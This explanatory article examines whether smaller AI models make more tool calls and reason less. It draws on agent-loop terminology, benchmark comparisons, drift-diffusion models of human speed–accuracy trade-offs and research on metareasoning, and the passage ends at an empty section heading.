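# Do smaller AI models act more and think less when they use tools?

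## The tool-use loop and the claim about smaller models

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, search the web or run a program by itself, so developers give it tools, which are outside functions that the model can request by name. They run the model in a loop where it writes some text, requests a tool, receives the result and continues until it submits an answer. A model that works this way, together with the software around it, is an AI agent. Agents write software, audit expense claims and search the web, and they run on models of very different sizes and prices.

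One claim about smaller models is that they act more and think less when they use tools. A large model would stop to work out what it needs, while a small one would try something, look at the result and try something else. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) makes a version of this claim, describing a "Reactive Mode" of short thinking and frequent tool calls for weaker models and a "Deliberative Mode" for the strongest. The idea combines four separate claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

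### How the loop runs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in five steps on its documentation page *How tool use works*. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with one or more structured requests, each containing a tool's name and inputs. The program, not the model, runs the tools. It then sends back the original messages, the model's reply and the new results. The cycle repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request, usually because the model has a final answer.

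The harness is the program that runs the tool calls, returns the results and sets limits, such as a maximum number of calls. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some people use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions, while others use "harness" for everything that isn't the model.

A tool call is one request to an outside function, such as a single search, file read or command. A round is one generation by the model, and it may contain no tool call, one or several. A round is different from a "turn". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's message to the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

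The model keeps no memory between rounds. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the harness has to package all past actions, the tool descriptions and the instructions again each time. This growing record is the context. In Codex, each new record begins with an exact copy of the old one, followed by whatever the last round added. *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that the output of each step therefore adds to the input the model must process in the next.

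Many current models write text for themselves before they act or answer. Developers measure this thinking in reasoning tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, the models can produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, both at the start and between tool calls. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but does not show the text, according to the same guide, so outsiders can measure only the amount of thinking. The customer also sets the level of effort, from "none" to "max" (not every model offers every level), so comparing a small model at low effort with a large one at high effort is partly a comparison of settings.

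### Two agents and one wrong total

Suppose a folder holds three sales files, and a user asks an agent which file states the wrong total.

| File | Amounts | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 120, 340, 95, 210 | 765 |
| South | 410, 88, 152, 275 | 952 |
| West | 300, 64, 181, 240 | 785 |

The South amounts add up to 925. Somebody swapped two digits.

The first agent uses about 100 reasoning tokens to work out that the files are probably short, so one command can print all three. It requests that command, and the harness runs it and adds the files' contents to the context. In the second round, the agent uses about 180 reasoning tokens to add up the columns, finds that South doesn't match, and requests a one-line script to check that sum. The script returns 925. In the third round, the agent uses another 20 reasoning tokens and gives the answer. The run took two calls, three rounds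 and 300 reasoning tokens.

The second agent writes about 20 reasoning tokens in each round and makes one call at a time. It lists the folder, then opens North, South and West in turn. It runs a script to add up North, but the script fails because it includes the column heading in the sum. The agent fixes the script and gets 765. It runs the script on West, then on South, and then opens South again to look up the stated total. It gives the same correct answer in the tenth round, after nine calls and 200 reasoning tokens.

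The size of the gap in thinking depends on the measure. The second agent wrote two-thirds as many reasoning tokens as the first over the whole run, but only a fifth as many per round. "Thinks less" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified. The claim about smaller models is about thinking between tool calls, so the per-round figure fits it better.

The second agent did better in one respect. It checked all three totals by script, which is more reliable than having a language model add them, while the first agent checked only one. But it wasted work on the failed script and the second look at South, and it used context inefficiently. The contents of North went through the model eight times in the second run and only twice in the first.

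*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 191 tasks with the same tools and harness. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took three steps and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took fifteen, and both were right. Human experts had mapped the evidence relevant to the task, and by that map, only two of each model's steps brought in new evidence.

An agent can also make several calls in one round, so counting calls and counting rounds can give different results. If the second agent had opened the three files in a single round, it would still have made nine calls, but in eight rounds instead of ten. The difference is much larger in an audit of 32 receipts that Liu and colleagues describe. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and used 14 calls in 12 rounds. GPT-6.1 Terra, a sibling model, requested a separate text scan of every receipt but sent the requests in large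 batches, using 50 calls in 9 rounds. Both got the audit right, but Terra acted more than three times as often as Sol when measured by calls and less often when measured by rounds.

### Size is not capability

Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Capability is success on tasks. Larger models tend to be more capable, which is why people switch from "smaller" to "weaker" without noticing, but size and capability are different properties, so a claim about smaller models is not the same as a claim about weaker ones.

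Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, both have 2.8 trillion parameters. On the harder tasks in the tests by Liu and colleagues, which require working out a strategy, Kimi-K3 solved 34.9% and the newer Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 65.1%, a difference that parameter count can't explain.

A newer small model can also beat an older large one. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announcement reports that a model with 27 billion parameters outscored its 397-billion-parameter predecessor on every major coding benchmark in the comparison, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where it scored 59.3 to the older model's 52.5. "Size" is ambiguous here, though, because the new model has fewer parameters in total but more active ones, meaning those used for each token. It uses all 27 billion, while the older model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only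 some of its parameters for each token, in this case 17 billion.

A model can also be larger than another in both total and active parameters and still be less capable. The Chinese model MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which has 15 billion parameters and uses 2.77 billion of them per token, scores 11 on the general index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models. Meta's larger Muse Glimmer 30B scores 6.

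OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, in parameters, of several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. Liu and colleagues could find comparable figures for only nine of their 27 models.

Customers can see a model's price tier, but not its size. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, GPT-6.1 Terra for lower cost and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost. These may also be its large, medium and small models, but price reflects many things besides parameter count, and price tiers don't reliably rank even capability. Claude Haiku 5.5 belongs to a cheaper Anthropic line than Claude Sonnet 5.5, yet it scored higher on the routine tasks set by Liu and colleagues, with 77.7% against 66.9%. Sonnet scored higher on the strategy tasks, with 41.9% against 25.6%. Applying a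 finding about price tiers to model size therefore requires a further argument.

### Four claims in one

With the vocabulary in place, the claim comes apart as follows:

1. Smaller models make more tool calls on the same task.
2. They reason less between calls.
3. The calls replace the reasoning.
4. Size is the cause.

The first two can be checked by counting, and either can hold without the other. A model could make nine calls and reason at length before each one. Another could both think less and act less, making a single call after very little reasoning and submitting whatever answer the result suggests.

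Even if both counts come out as the claim predicts, the third part doesn't follow, namely that the model substitutes extra calls for thinking. The second agent above fits that explanation, since it found out by opening and re-opening files what the first agent planned for in advance. But a weaker model might simply get less out of each step and so need more steps of every kind. For example, its scripts might fail more often, or it might miss a figure that is already in the context. More thinking might not save that model any calls. Counting calls and tokens across different models isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. A better test is to make one model think more before it acts and see whether it makes fewer calls.

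The fourth part is the hardest to establish because it requires models that differ in size and in as little else as possible. Companies rarely build such models, and a small model usually differs from a larger one in the same family in training as well as in parameters. Familiarity with the tools also matters. Anthropic says that Claude calls certain tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, because its training included thousands of successful runs with exactly those tools. A small model given tools that were not in its training may well produce a string of failed calls for reasons that have little to do with its size or how much it thinks.

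### Why raw call counts mislead

Comparing the average number of calls a small model and a large one make on the same tasks is a flawed test of the first part of the claim, because failed runs are long. In tests by Liu and colleagues, all 27 models averaged more calls and more rounds in failed runs than in successful ones. For the median model, a failed run took about twice as many rounds as a successful one.

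A little arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. Imagine two models with identical habits. Each takes 10 rounds when it succeeds and 21 when it fails. The stronger one solves 80% of the tasks and the weaker one 40%. Their averages are then

- stronger model: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 21 = 12.2 rounds
- weaker model: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 21 = 16.6 rounds

The weaker model seems to need 36% more rounds, although nothing about its way of working is different. It just fails more often.

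Dropping the failures doesn't solve the problem, because the two models succeed on different tasks. Suppose easy tasks take 5 calls and hard ones take 30 for either model. A weak model that solves only the easy tasks will average 5 calls per success, and a strong model that solves equal numbers of both will average 17.5. The weak model then looks like the careful one, but the difference again comes from the mix of tasks.

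The remedy is a matched comparison, which includes only tasks that both models solved. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents' costs at a comparable level of effectiveness. But the set of shared tasks shrinks quickly as more models are included. Only 18 of the 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models, so Liu and colleagues compared models two at a time.

The tasks in a matched comparison, those that both models solve, tend to be the easier ones. For the larger and smaller versions of MiMo-V2.6, 95 of the 102 shared tasks were routine. A matched comparison also leaves out every failed run, where a habit of quick trial and error may do the most harm. It is still the fairest way to test whether one model makes more calls than another to do the same job, and a raw average should carry little weight next to it.

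On that fairer test, the first part of the claim has the best support. The weaker model usually makes more calls, although it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from size and how much from training. The evidence for the other parts is less consistent, but in some systems tool calls and reasoning do appear to substitute for each other. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), tool calls by a team of 8-billion-parameter agents fell by nearly half when the coordinating agent reasoned explicitly.

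## Speed, accuracy and the accumulation of evidence

A person who gives a quick wrong answer may be bad at the task or may have stopped thinking too early. Psychologists have a standard tool for telling these apart, the drift-diffusion model. Roger Ratcliff introduced it in 1978 to describe memory, and researchers now use it for many kinds of choice between two options. The model estimates ability and caution separately, using both how often people are right and how long they take.

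### How the model works

In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots. Some move together, either left or right, and the rest move at random. The person has to say which way the group is moving. A single glance is unreliable, so it helps to keep watching and add up the evidence.

The model represents the evidence so far as one number, which starts at 0. Positive values favor the right answer and negative values the wrong one. The person answers correctly if the number reaches +a first and makes an error if it reaches −a first. The boundary, a, is the amount of evidence the person requires before deciding. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, and it depends on both the person and how clear the dots are.

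Over a short time dt, the evidence changes by v·dt plus a random amount with mean 0 and variance dt. (Here and below, the noise is set to 1 and the unit of time is arbitrary.) Drift adds up in proportion to time, but the random changes partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of time. Suppose a person with a drift of 1 has to answer after exactly 1 unit of time. The evidence then averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and it points the wrong way in 16% of cases. After 4 units it averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and points the wrong way in only 2%. A person with half the drift needs 4 units to get down to 16%.

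Usually people can answer whenever they like. For that case, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), give two formulas, which simplify as follows when the noise is 1:

- error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av))
- mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

When the evidence reaches a boundary, the odds that the answer is right are exp(2av) to 1, which gives the error rate. The term tanh(av) is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so decisions end, on average, with a·tanh(av) of evidence for the right answer. Evidence builds up at a rate of v, so dividing by v gives the average decision time.

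Reading the screen and pressing a button also take time. The model adds this as a separate quantity, the nondecision time.

The model describes how an efficient decision-maker would choose, in addition to how people do. Its step-by-step version is a statistical test that George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently in the 1940s. For any given error rate, no other procedure needs fewer observations on average. Someone who decides this way can become more accurate by waiting longer, or faster by accepting more errors, but can't improve both without a higher drift.

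### Same errors, different times

The formulas show what happens to a person with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1 when one or both change.

| Case | Drift | Boundary | Errors | Decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Half the drift | 0.5 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.92 |
| Half the boundary | 1 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| Half the drift, twice the boundary | 0.5 | 2 | 11.9% | 3.05 |

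Halving the drift and halving the boundary produce the same error rate, because errors depend only on the product of the two. But the less able person takes slightly longer than before, while the less cautious one takes less than a third of the time. Low ability can therefore be distinguished from low caution by using response times together with error rates.

The last row shows how much more time a person needs to make up for low ability. Someone with half the drift can get back to 11.9% errors only by requiring twice as much evidence, and because they collect it at half the speed, they take four times as long.

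Extra caution also has diminishing returns. With a drift of 1, raising the boundary from 0.5 to 1 lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points and adds 0.53 units of time. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the error rate by another 10 points and adds 1.17 units. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds about as much time as the previous step but lowers the error rate by less than 2 points.

This curve is a problem for the common shortcut of combining speed and accuracy into one "efficiency" score by dividing time by the share of right answers. Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* that the shortcut relies on a straight-line relation between the two. In the table, the person with half the boundary scores as much more efficient than the one at the starting point (0.32 against 0.86, where lower is better), although their ability is identical.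 Stafford and colleagues recommend estimating the drift instead, which detected real differences in ability with far fewer participants in their simulated experiments.

### When a quick guess is the best policy

How cautious a person should be depends on their goal, which is not part of the model. One natural goal is to earn as many rewards as possible per unit of time over a long series of choices, where each right answer earns one reward and a wrong answer earns none. The reward rate is then the share of right answers divided by the average trial length, which is the average decision time plus a fixed delay D before the next decision can begin.

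Bogacz and colleagues prove that exactly one boundary maximizes this rate. With noise 1, it is the value of a that satisfies

exp(2av) + 2av = 1 + 2v²D

The equation has no neat solution, but a computer can solve it instantly. The results below use a delay of 2.

| Drift | Best boundary | Errors | Decision time | Rewards per unit of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 49.5% | 0.01 | 0.251 |
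| 0.5 | 0.44 | 39.1% | 0.19 | 0.278 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 21.3% | 0.37 | 0.331 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.0% | 0.09 | 0.474 |

A person with a drift of 0.1 does best by guessing almost at once, because deliberating improves their accuracy so little that the time is better spent on the next trial. If they used the boundary of 0.65 that suits a person with a drift of 1, their accuracy would rise from 50.5% to 53%, but their reward rate would fall from 0.251 to 0.220. Guessing without looking would give them a reward rate of 0.250.

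Too much caution can produce a lower reward rate than blind guessing. The two rates are equal when a = vD, where a is the boundary, v is the drift and D is the delay. With a delay of 2, a person with a drift of 1 can raise the boundary to 2 before guessing would earn a higher reward rate. For a person with a drift of 0.1, the limit is 0.2.

The best boundary rises with drift to a peak of about 0.69 when the drift is 1.45. It then falls, because a very able person needs only a moment to be nearly certain. The best decision time also rises and then falls. Quick answers can therefore come from people who find a task very easy or nearly hopeless, and speed may be the right choice in both cases.

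A longer delay makes each trial more valuable, so it is worth taking more care. At a drift of 1, increasing the delay from 2 to 10 raises the best boundary from 0.65 to 1.45. An extra delay after errors has the same effect on the best boundary as an equal delay after every answer.

The case for quick guessing depends heavily on the assumption that a wrong answer wastes only time. Bogacz and colleagues also consider a reward rate that subtracts a penalty for each error. If the penalty is as large as the reward and the delay is 2, the best boundary is 1.15 at a drift of 1 and 1.41 at a drift of 0.1. The less able person, who should hurry when errors carry no penalty, should now be the more cautious one and take about twice as long over each decision (1.97 against 0.94), even though they will still be wrong 43% of the time.

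Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested the theory in two experiments that varied the delays between choices. On average, participants were slower and more accurate than the best policy. But the 30–50% who earned the most matched all four predictions tested, including that their boundaries would equal the calculated optimum. Selecting the highest earners makes a match more likely, because their boundaries are the ones that worked well.

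The others may have cared about being right as well as about being paid. They may also have allowed for their own poor sense of time, which would be reasonable, because too much caution lowers the reward rate less than too little. At a drift of 1 and a delay of 2, a boundary that is 0.3 too high lowers the reward rate by about 3%, and one that is 0.3 too low lowers it by about 5%. Inexperience could be another reason. *Of monkeys and men*, a 2015 paper on impatience in decisions, notes that the evidence for excess caution comes from people who were not yet fully familiar with the task. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found reward rates close to the optimum in a task where people combined information from several senses.

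People also respond to penalties in the direction the theory predicts. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021), larger penalties for errors raised the boundary, while larger rewards lowered it. Larger rewards also raised the drift, so drift reflects effort as well as ability.

### Instructions change the boundary

If the boundary measures caution, telling people to hurry should lower only the boundary, and making the task harder should lower only the drift.

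In *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks*, Herz, Tan and colleagues (2017) asked 11 patients with Parkinson's disease and 18 healthy people of similar age to judge the direction of moving dots. They varied both the share of dots that moved together, which was either 8% or 50%, and the instructions, which alternated between speed and accuracy in blocks of 20 trials.

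| Group | Condition | Response time | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | Easy dots | 974 ms | 95.7% |
| Patients | Hard dots | 1,478 ms | 73.9% |
| Patients | Told to be fast | 1,146 ms | 83.9% |
| Patients | Told to be accurate | 1,306 ms | 85.7% |
| Healthy | Easy dots | 652 ms | 98.9% |
| Healthy | Hard dots | 1,238 ms | 81.8% |
| Healthy | Told to be fast | 879 ms | 89.9% |
| Healthy | Told to be accurate | 1,011 ms | 90.9% |

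People were slower and less accurate when the dots were harder to judge, as expected if drift is lower. Instructions to be accurate made them slower without making them less accurate. In the fitted model, difficulty changed the drift. The instructions changed the boundary in both groups and had no clear effect on drift.

A lower boundary should produce more errors, but the differences in accuracy between instructions were only 1 to 2 points, too small to rule out chance. The evidence that the boundary moved therefore comes mostly from the response times. The errors do offer some support, because after instructions to be accurate, the patients' mistakes were concentrated among their slow responses, a pattern that earlier studies had linked to high boundaries.

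Other experiments mostly support the same division. Arnold, Bröder and Bayen (2014), in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, ran three memory experiments, each designed to change one quantity in the model. Each manipulation mainly affected its target but had smaller effects on other quantities. They also describe an earlier experiment by Voss, Rothermund and Voss, in which people judged whether a pattern contained more orange or more blue dots. Harder patterns lowered the drift. Instructions to be accurate raised the boundary but also lengthened the nondecision time, perhaps because people in no hurry press the button more slowly. The estimated boundary is therefore a good but imperfect measure of caution.

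Working with a partner can also move the boundary. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers, 2025), people did a task alone and then in pairs, where each could see the other's answer as soon as it came. The less cautious member of a pair raised their boundary when paired, and the more cautious member lowered theirs. How much evidence a person requires depends partly on circumstances, so a single session shows only how cautious they were in that setting.

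### Ability shows mainly in the drift

Research on individual differences supports the same conclusion. People of higher and lower intelligence differ mainly in how fast they gain evidence, and intelligence isn't consistently linked to how much evidence they require before deciding.

Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon (2010) measured IQ with a vocabulary test and a matrix test, in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of figures. They then estimated drift in several quick tasks. *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence* (Lerche, von Krause and colleagues, 2020) reviews that study and reports that IQ correlated with drift at 0.53 when people judged whether a string of letters was a word, at 0.55 in a memory task, and less strongly when people judged quantities. The first two correlations are strong by the standards of psychology, but even the larger one accounts for only about 30% of the variation.

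The studies that Lerche and colleagues review used few tasks, all of them easy. In their own experiment, 125 people did 18 tasks with verbal, numerical or figural material. Some tasks took about 0.6 seconds per answer and others about 3 seconds. People with high drift in one task tended to have high drift in the others, and this shared component was strongly related to general intelligence. Drift in each type of task, whether verbal, numerical or figural, was also specifically related to intelligence scores for that type of material. Drift in the slower tasks helped explain intelligence beyond what drift in the faster tasks explained, which suggests that the link involves more than fast reactions.

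An experiment by Kuroda and colleagues shows how caution can hide ability. The researchers analyzed data from 84 people, who saw 40 red and blue dots for a third of a second and had up to 10 seconds to say which color was more common. A right answer earned 100 points, minus 2 for each second taken, and a wrong one earned nothing. Working alone, people took 2.27 seconds on average and got 67.4% right. Slower people tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57.

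A higher drift and a higher boundary each improved accuracy by about the same amount, but only the boundary had a clear effect on response time. The slow people were therefore mainly the cautious ones, not necessarily those who were better at the task. Drift and boundary had a correlation of −0.19, with a plausible range from −0.41 to 0.03, so somebody's caution was little or no guide to how quickly they gained evidence.

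Responses may also be slow for reasons unrelated to the decision itself. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* (2026) reports results for between 162 and 193 older adults in each of three tasks. Older participants had longer nondecision times in all three tasks (correlations of 0.33 to 0.39), lower drift in only two (about −0.19 and −0.18), and a higher boundary in only one (0.16). Much of the slowing with age in this group therefore happened before or after the decision.

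### Able people slow down on hard problems

All these tasks take a few seconds at most. On longer problems, the relation between ability and speed can reverse.

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analyzed data from 1,176 people who had taken a matrix test with 24 questions of increasing difficulty and no time limit. People with higher general intelligence were faster on simple speed tests but took longer to answer correctly on the matrix test, where the correlation between intelligence and median response time was 0.50.

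Part of that correlation arises because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row. High scorers therefore reach more of the hard questions, which take everyone longer. To account for this, Schirner and colleagues compared people question by question. High scorers were faster on the first 8 questions and slower on the remaining 16. This comparison is much fairer, but it includes only correct answers, and a low scorer's correct answers to very hard questions probably include some lucky guesses, which tend to be quick.

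One explanation is that able people are more cautious on problems that require it. A matrix problem breaks down into smaller problems, and Schirner and colleagues argue that a person has to delay the larger decision until the smaller problems are solved. They built computer models of the brains of 650 of the participants, and the models of people with higher scores made slower decisions and fewer mistakes. In the drift-diffusion model, this caution would appear as a higher boundary on hard problems.

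But maximizing reward rate can produce the same reversal without any difference in temperament. Suppose an able person has a drift of 5 on easy questions and 1 on hard ones, while a less able person has 1 and 0.1. If both choose the boundary that maximizes their reward rate for a delay of 2, the able person takes 0.09 on an easy question and the less able one takes 0.37. On a hard question, the able person takes 0.37, while the less able one gives up and guesses after 0.01. The able person is faster on easy questions, and is slower on hard ones only because thinking about them is still worth the time.

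The test didn't pay people by the minute, so this is only an analogy, with boredom or effort in place of lost rewards. Schirner and colleagues didn't estimate drift or boundary for their participants, and researchers have often recommended the drift-diffusion model only for decisions that take up to about 1.5 seconds on average. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right. An experiment could test this by getting low scorers to spend longer on the hard questions. Their scores should rise noticeably if they had been stopping too soon, but barely change if they had been gaining almost nothing from the extra thought.

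## Thinking and acting as two ways of gaining information

People who watch moving dots can gain evidence only by watching longer. An agent can either think more about what is already in its context or call a tool to bring in new information. It can also stop and submit an answer. Whether a smaller model acts too much or thinks too little depends on how much each option would help and how much time and compute it would take.

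### When another step is worth taking

The standard theory of this choice is rational metareasoning, which Russell and Wefald set out in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of a computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for the computing. When no further computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

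The rule also applies to tool calls that only fetch information. These calls supply missing facts, and the agent can then think to work out what the known facts imply. In the earlier example of three sales files, the agent had to open the South file because it couldn't find the amounts by thinking. Once the file was in its context, opening it again would have added nothing, and the useful step was to add up the column.

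The value of a step is hard to judge because several steps together can be worth more than each one alone. Suppose an agent believes that answer A is right with a probability of 70% and answer B with 30%, and it can run a check that points to the right answer 70% of the time. A single check can't improve its accuracy. If the result supports A, the agent keeps A, and if it supports B, the two answers become equally likely and the agent still has no reason to switch. But two results for B would make B the better answer, with a probability of 70%. This happens in 21% of cases, and switching to B in those cases raises the agent's accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. If the agent skips the second check whenever the first supports A, it needs only 1.42 checks on average.

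An agent that looks only one step ahead would never run the first check. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes this as a general weakness of shortsighted rules. It proves that whenever such a rule recommends another computation, the best policy does too. But the best policy often continues when the rule would stop, because it can take more than one result to change the agent's decision. An agent can therefore commit too early without being careless about accuracy.

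Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If a right answer is worth $1 and a check costs 1 cent, an agent that is 70% sure should run at most 30 checks on average, and one that is 95% sure should run at most 5. A weaker model often has more reason to be unsure, so its extra tool calls may be sensible.

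It is uncertain whether language models weigh costs and gains in this way. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families on 3,000 logic puzzles, each with 3 to 16 variables, two of which determined an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair of variables after another when there were few variables, but tended to go through the evidence and rule out many pairs at once when there were more. They switched to the second method less, or hardly at all, on puzzles where a single observation ruled out few pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can become sensitive to the cost of thinking without being explicitly rewarded for saving computation. The models may instead have learned from their training text which method suits which kind of puzzle, without weighing anything. The study also can't show how a model chooses between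 thinking and looking something up, because the puzzles contained all the evidence from the start.

### Calls that inform and calls that change things

*On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) separates pragmatic actions, which bring an agent closer to its goal, from epistemic actions, which only make the problem easier to solve. It studies Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and moves falling shapes to fill complete rows.

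Players turned shapes more than they needed to, and sometimes began before the whole shape was on the screen. If they had decided where a shape should go before touching it, they would have turned it only as far as necessary, which averages 1.5 turns for a shape with four distinct orientations. Turning a shape early exposed its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players turned shapes early more often when neither the visible part nor its column revealed which shape was coming, which is when the extra information was useful.

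Turning a shape was also faster than imagining the turn. A player can turn a shape by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that doing so mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot test with three players. Even experts made extra turns, so trying something to see what happens can be a skilled way to play.

Reading a file is an epistemic action, while deleting one is pragmatic. Many tool calls are both, since running a test script, for example, may reveal a fault and also overwrite a database. For this reason, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, distinguishes tool calls from interactions with the interface.

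The difference matters because the two kinds of action have different downsides. Hay and colleagues point out that a simulated trial usually takes the same effort whichever action it simulates, while a real trial has all the downsides of the real action. A Tetris player who turns a shape too far can bring it back with up to three more keystrokes, but an agent that sends the wrong email can't take it back. The case for acting is strongest when a tool call uses few resources, provides useful information and is easy to undo.

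### The case for acting

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared giving an agent extra steps with having it think more at each step. The agent used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of test websites, including a shop and a forum. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need about 6.

One experiment compared three ways of using more tokens. The first asked the agent to reconsider whenever it declared a task finished, and let it continue. The second made it think longer before every action. The third generated 3, 5 or 7 candidate actions at each step and took a majority vote. Reconsidering raised the success rate from 23% to at least 28%, while the other methods gained less than 3 points for the same amount of computing. When told to think longer before acting, the agent changed its action only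 15% of the time, and most of those changes only reordered subtasks.

Shen and colleagues argue that an extra step brings in new information, while longer thinking reorganizes what the agent already has. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it first appears to. On 62 tasks, a gain of 5 points is about three tasks. The successful prompt also told the agent to "pause and think again" when it was about to stop, so it added thinking as well as steps. The result may mainly show that the agent had been stopping too soon. Some thinking clearly helped, since an agent that reasoned before each action solved 23.8% of the tasks, while one that only acted solved 14.8%.

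They then trained the same model to use more steps and tested it on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites.

| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Always 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Always 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

As the limit rose from 10 to 30, the agent took more steps, wrote less reasoning at each one, and succeeded more often. So a model of fixed size can learn to act more and think less per step while improving at its task. But the agent that always had a limit of 30 began exploring aimlessly and did worse than the untrained model on WebVoyager.

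Thinking instead of looking can also go wrong. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, analyzed 3,908 runs in which 19 models tried to fix real software problems. Another language model read each run, without being told whether the fix had worked, and scored it from 0 to 10 for "overthinking". It gave high scores to runs in which the agent planned at length without acting, issued a chain of dependent actions without waiting for results, or gave up because of what it predicted would happen. Each extra point was associated with a drop in the share of problems solved of about 8 percentage points across reasoning models and about 16 across other models.

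Part of this link is built into the score, since an agent that gives up without making a fix has failed almost by definition. A comparison within one model is more informative because it rules out differences between models as the explanation. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of the problems at low reasoning effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each problem and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%, and with three runs it solved 30.3%. However, choosing the run with the lowest score may mostly have removed the runs that gave up.

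The overthinking score is better understood as a measure of how much a model relies on guesses when it could have checked. Its name is misleading, because o1 used more reasoning tokens at high effort than at low effort, yet scored lower for overthinking (2.43 against 2.77) and solved more problems. The score also depends on the interface. When o1 at high effort could request tools in its built-in format, its score fell to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%.

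Cuadron and colleagues compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two families, and in both families the smaller models tended to score higher for overthinking. This is some evidence against the idea that small models learn by quick trial and error. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures, but they didn't test this.

How much a model gains from tools or thinking depends heavily on the task. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* tested tools and thinking separately on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using GAIA (questions for a general assistant), MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several documents), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition).

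| Qwen3-8B with | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 4.8% | 4.0% | 44.9% | 18.3% |
| Thinking only | 8.5% | 6.0% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Tools only | 15.2% | 10.5% | 39.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 21.8% | 13.0% | 45.5% | 40.0% |

Tools helped more when the model had to look up the answer, and thinking helped more when it could work the answer out. On GPQA, tools made the model worse because search results overrode its existing knowledge. Thinking helped more consistently across these four benchmarks, but on GAIA the largest gain from a single addition came from tools.

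The same study also tested a team in which one agent plans and delegates tool use to others. When the planning agent reasoned explicitly, tool calls fell from 72 to 5 on GPQA and to zero on AIME. On MuSiQue, they stayed high in every setup. Reasoning replaced tool calls only where it could supply the answer without a search for facts.

One GAIA question was about a line of dialogue in an online video. Without explicit reasoning, the planning agent requested a video tool that didn't exist and kept requesting it until it had used all 15 rounds. With reasoning, it identified that the tool was missing and found the line with one web search. In other cases, reasoning caused mistakes because the agent concluded that a source was inaccessible without trying to open it.

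### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

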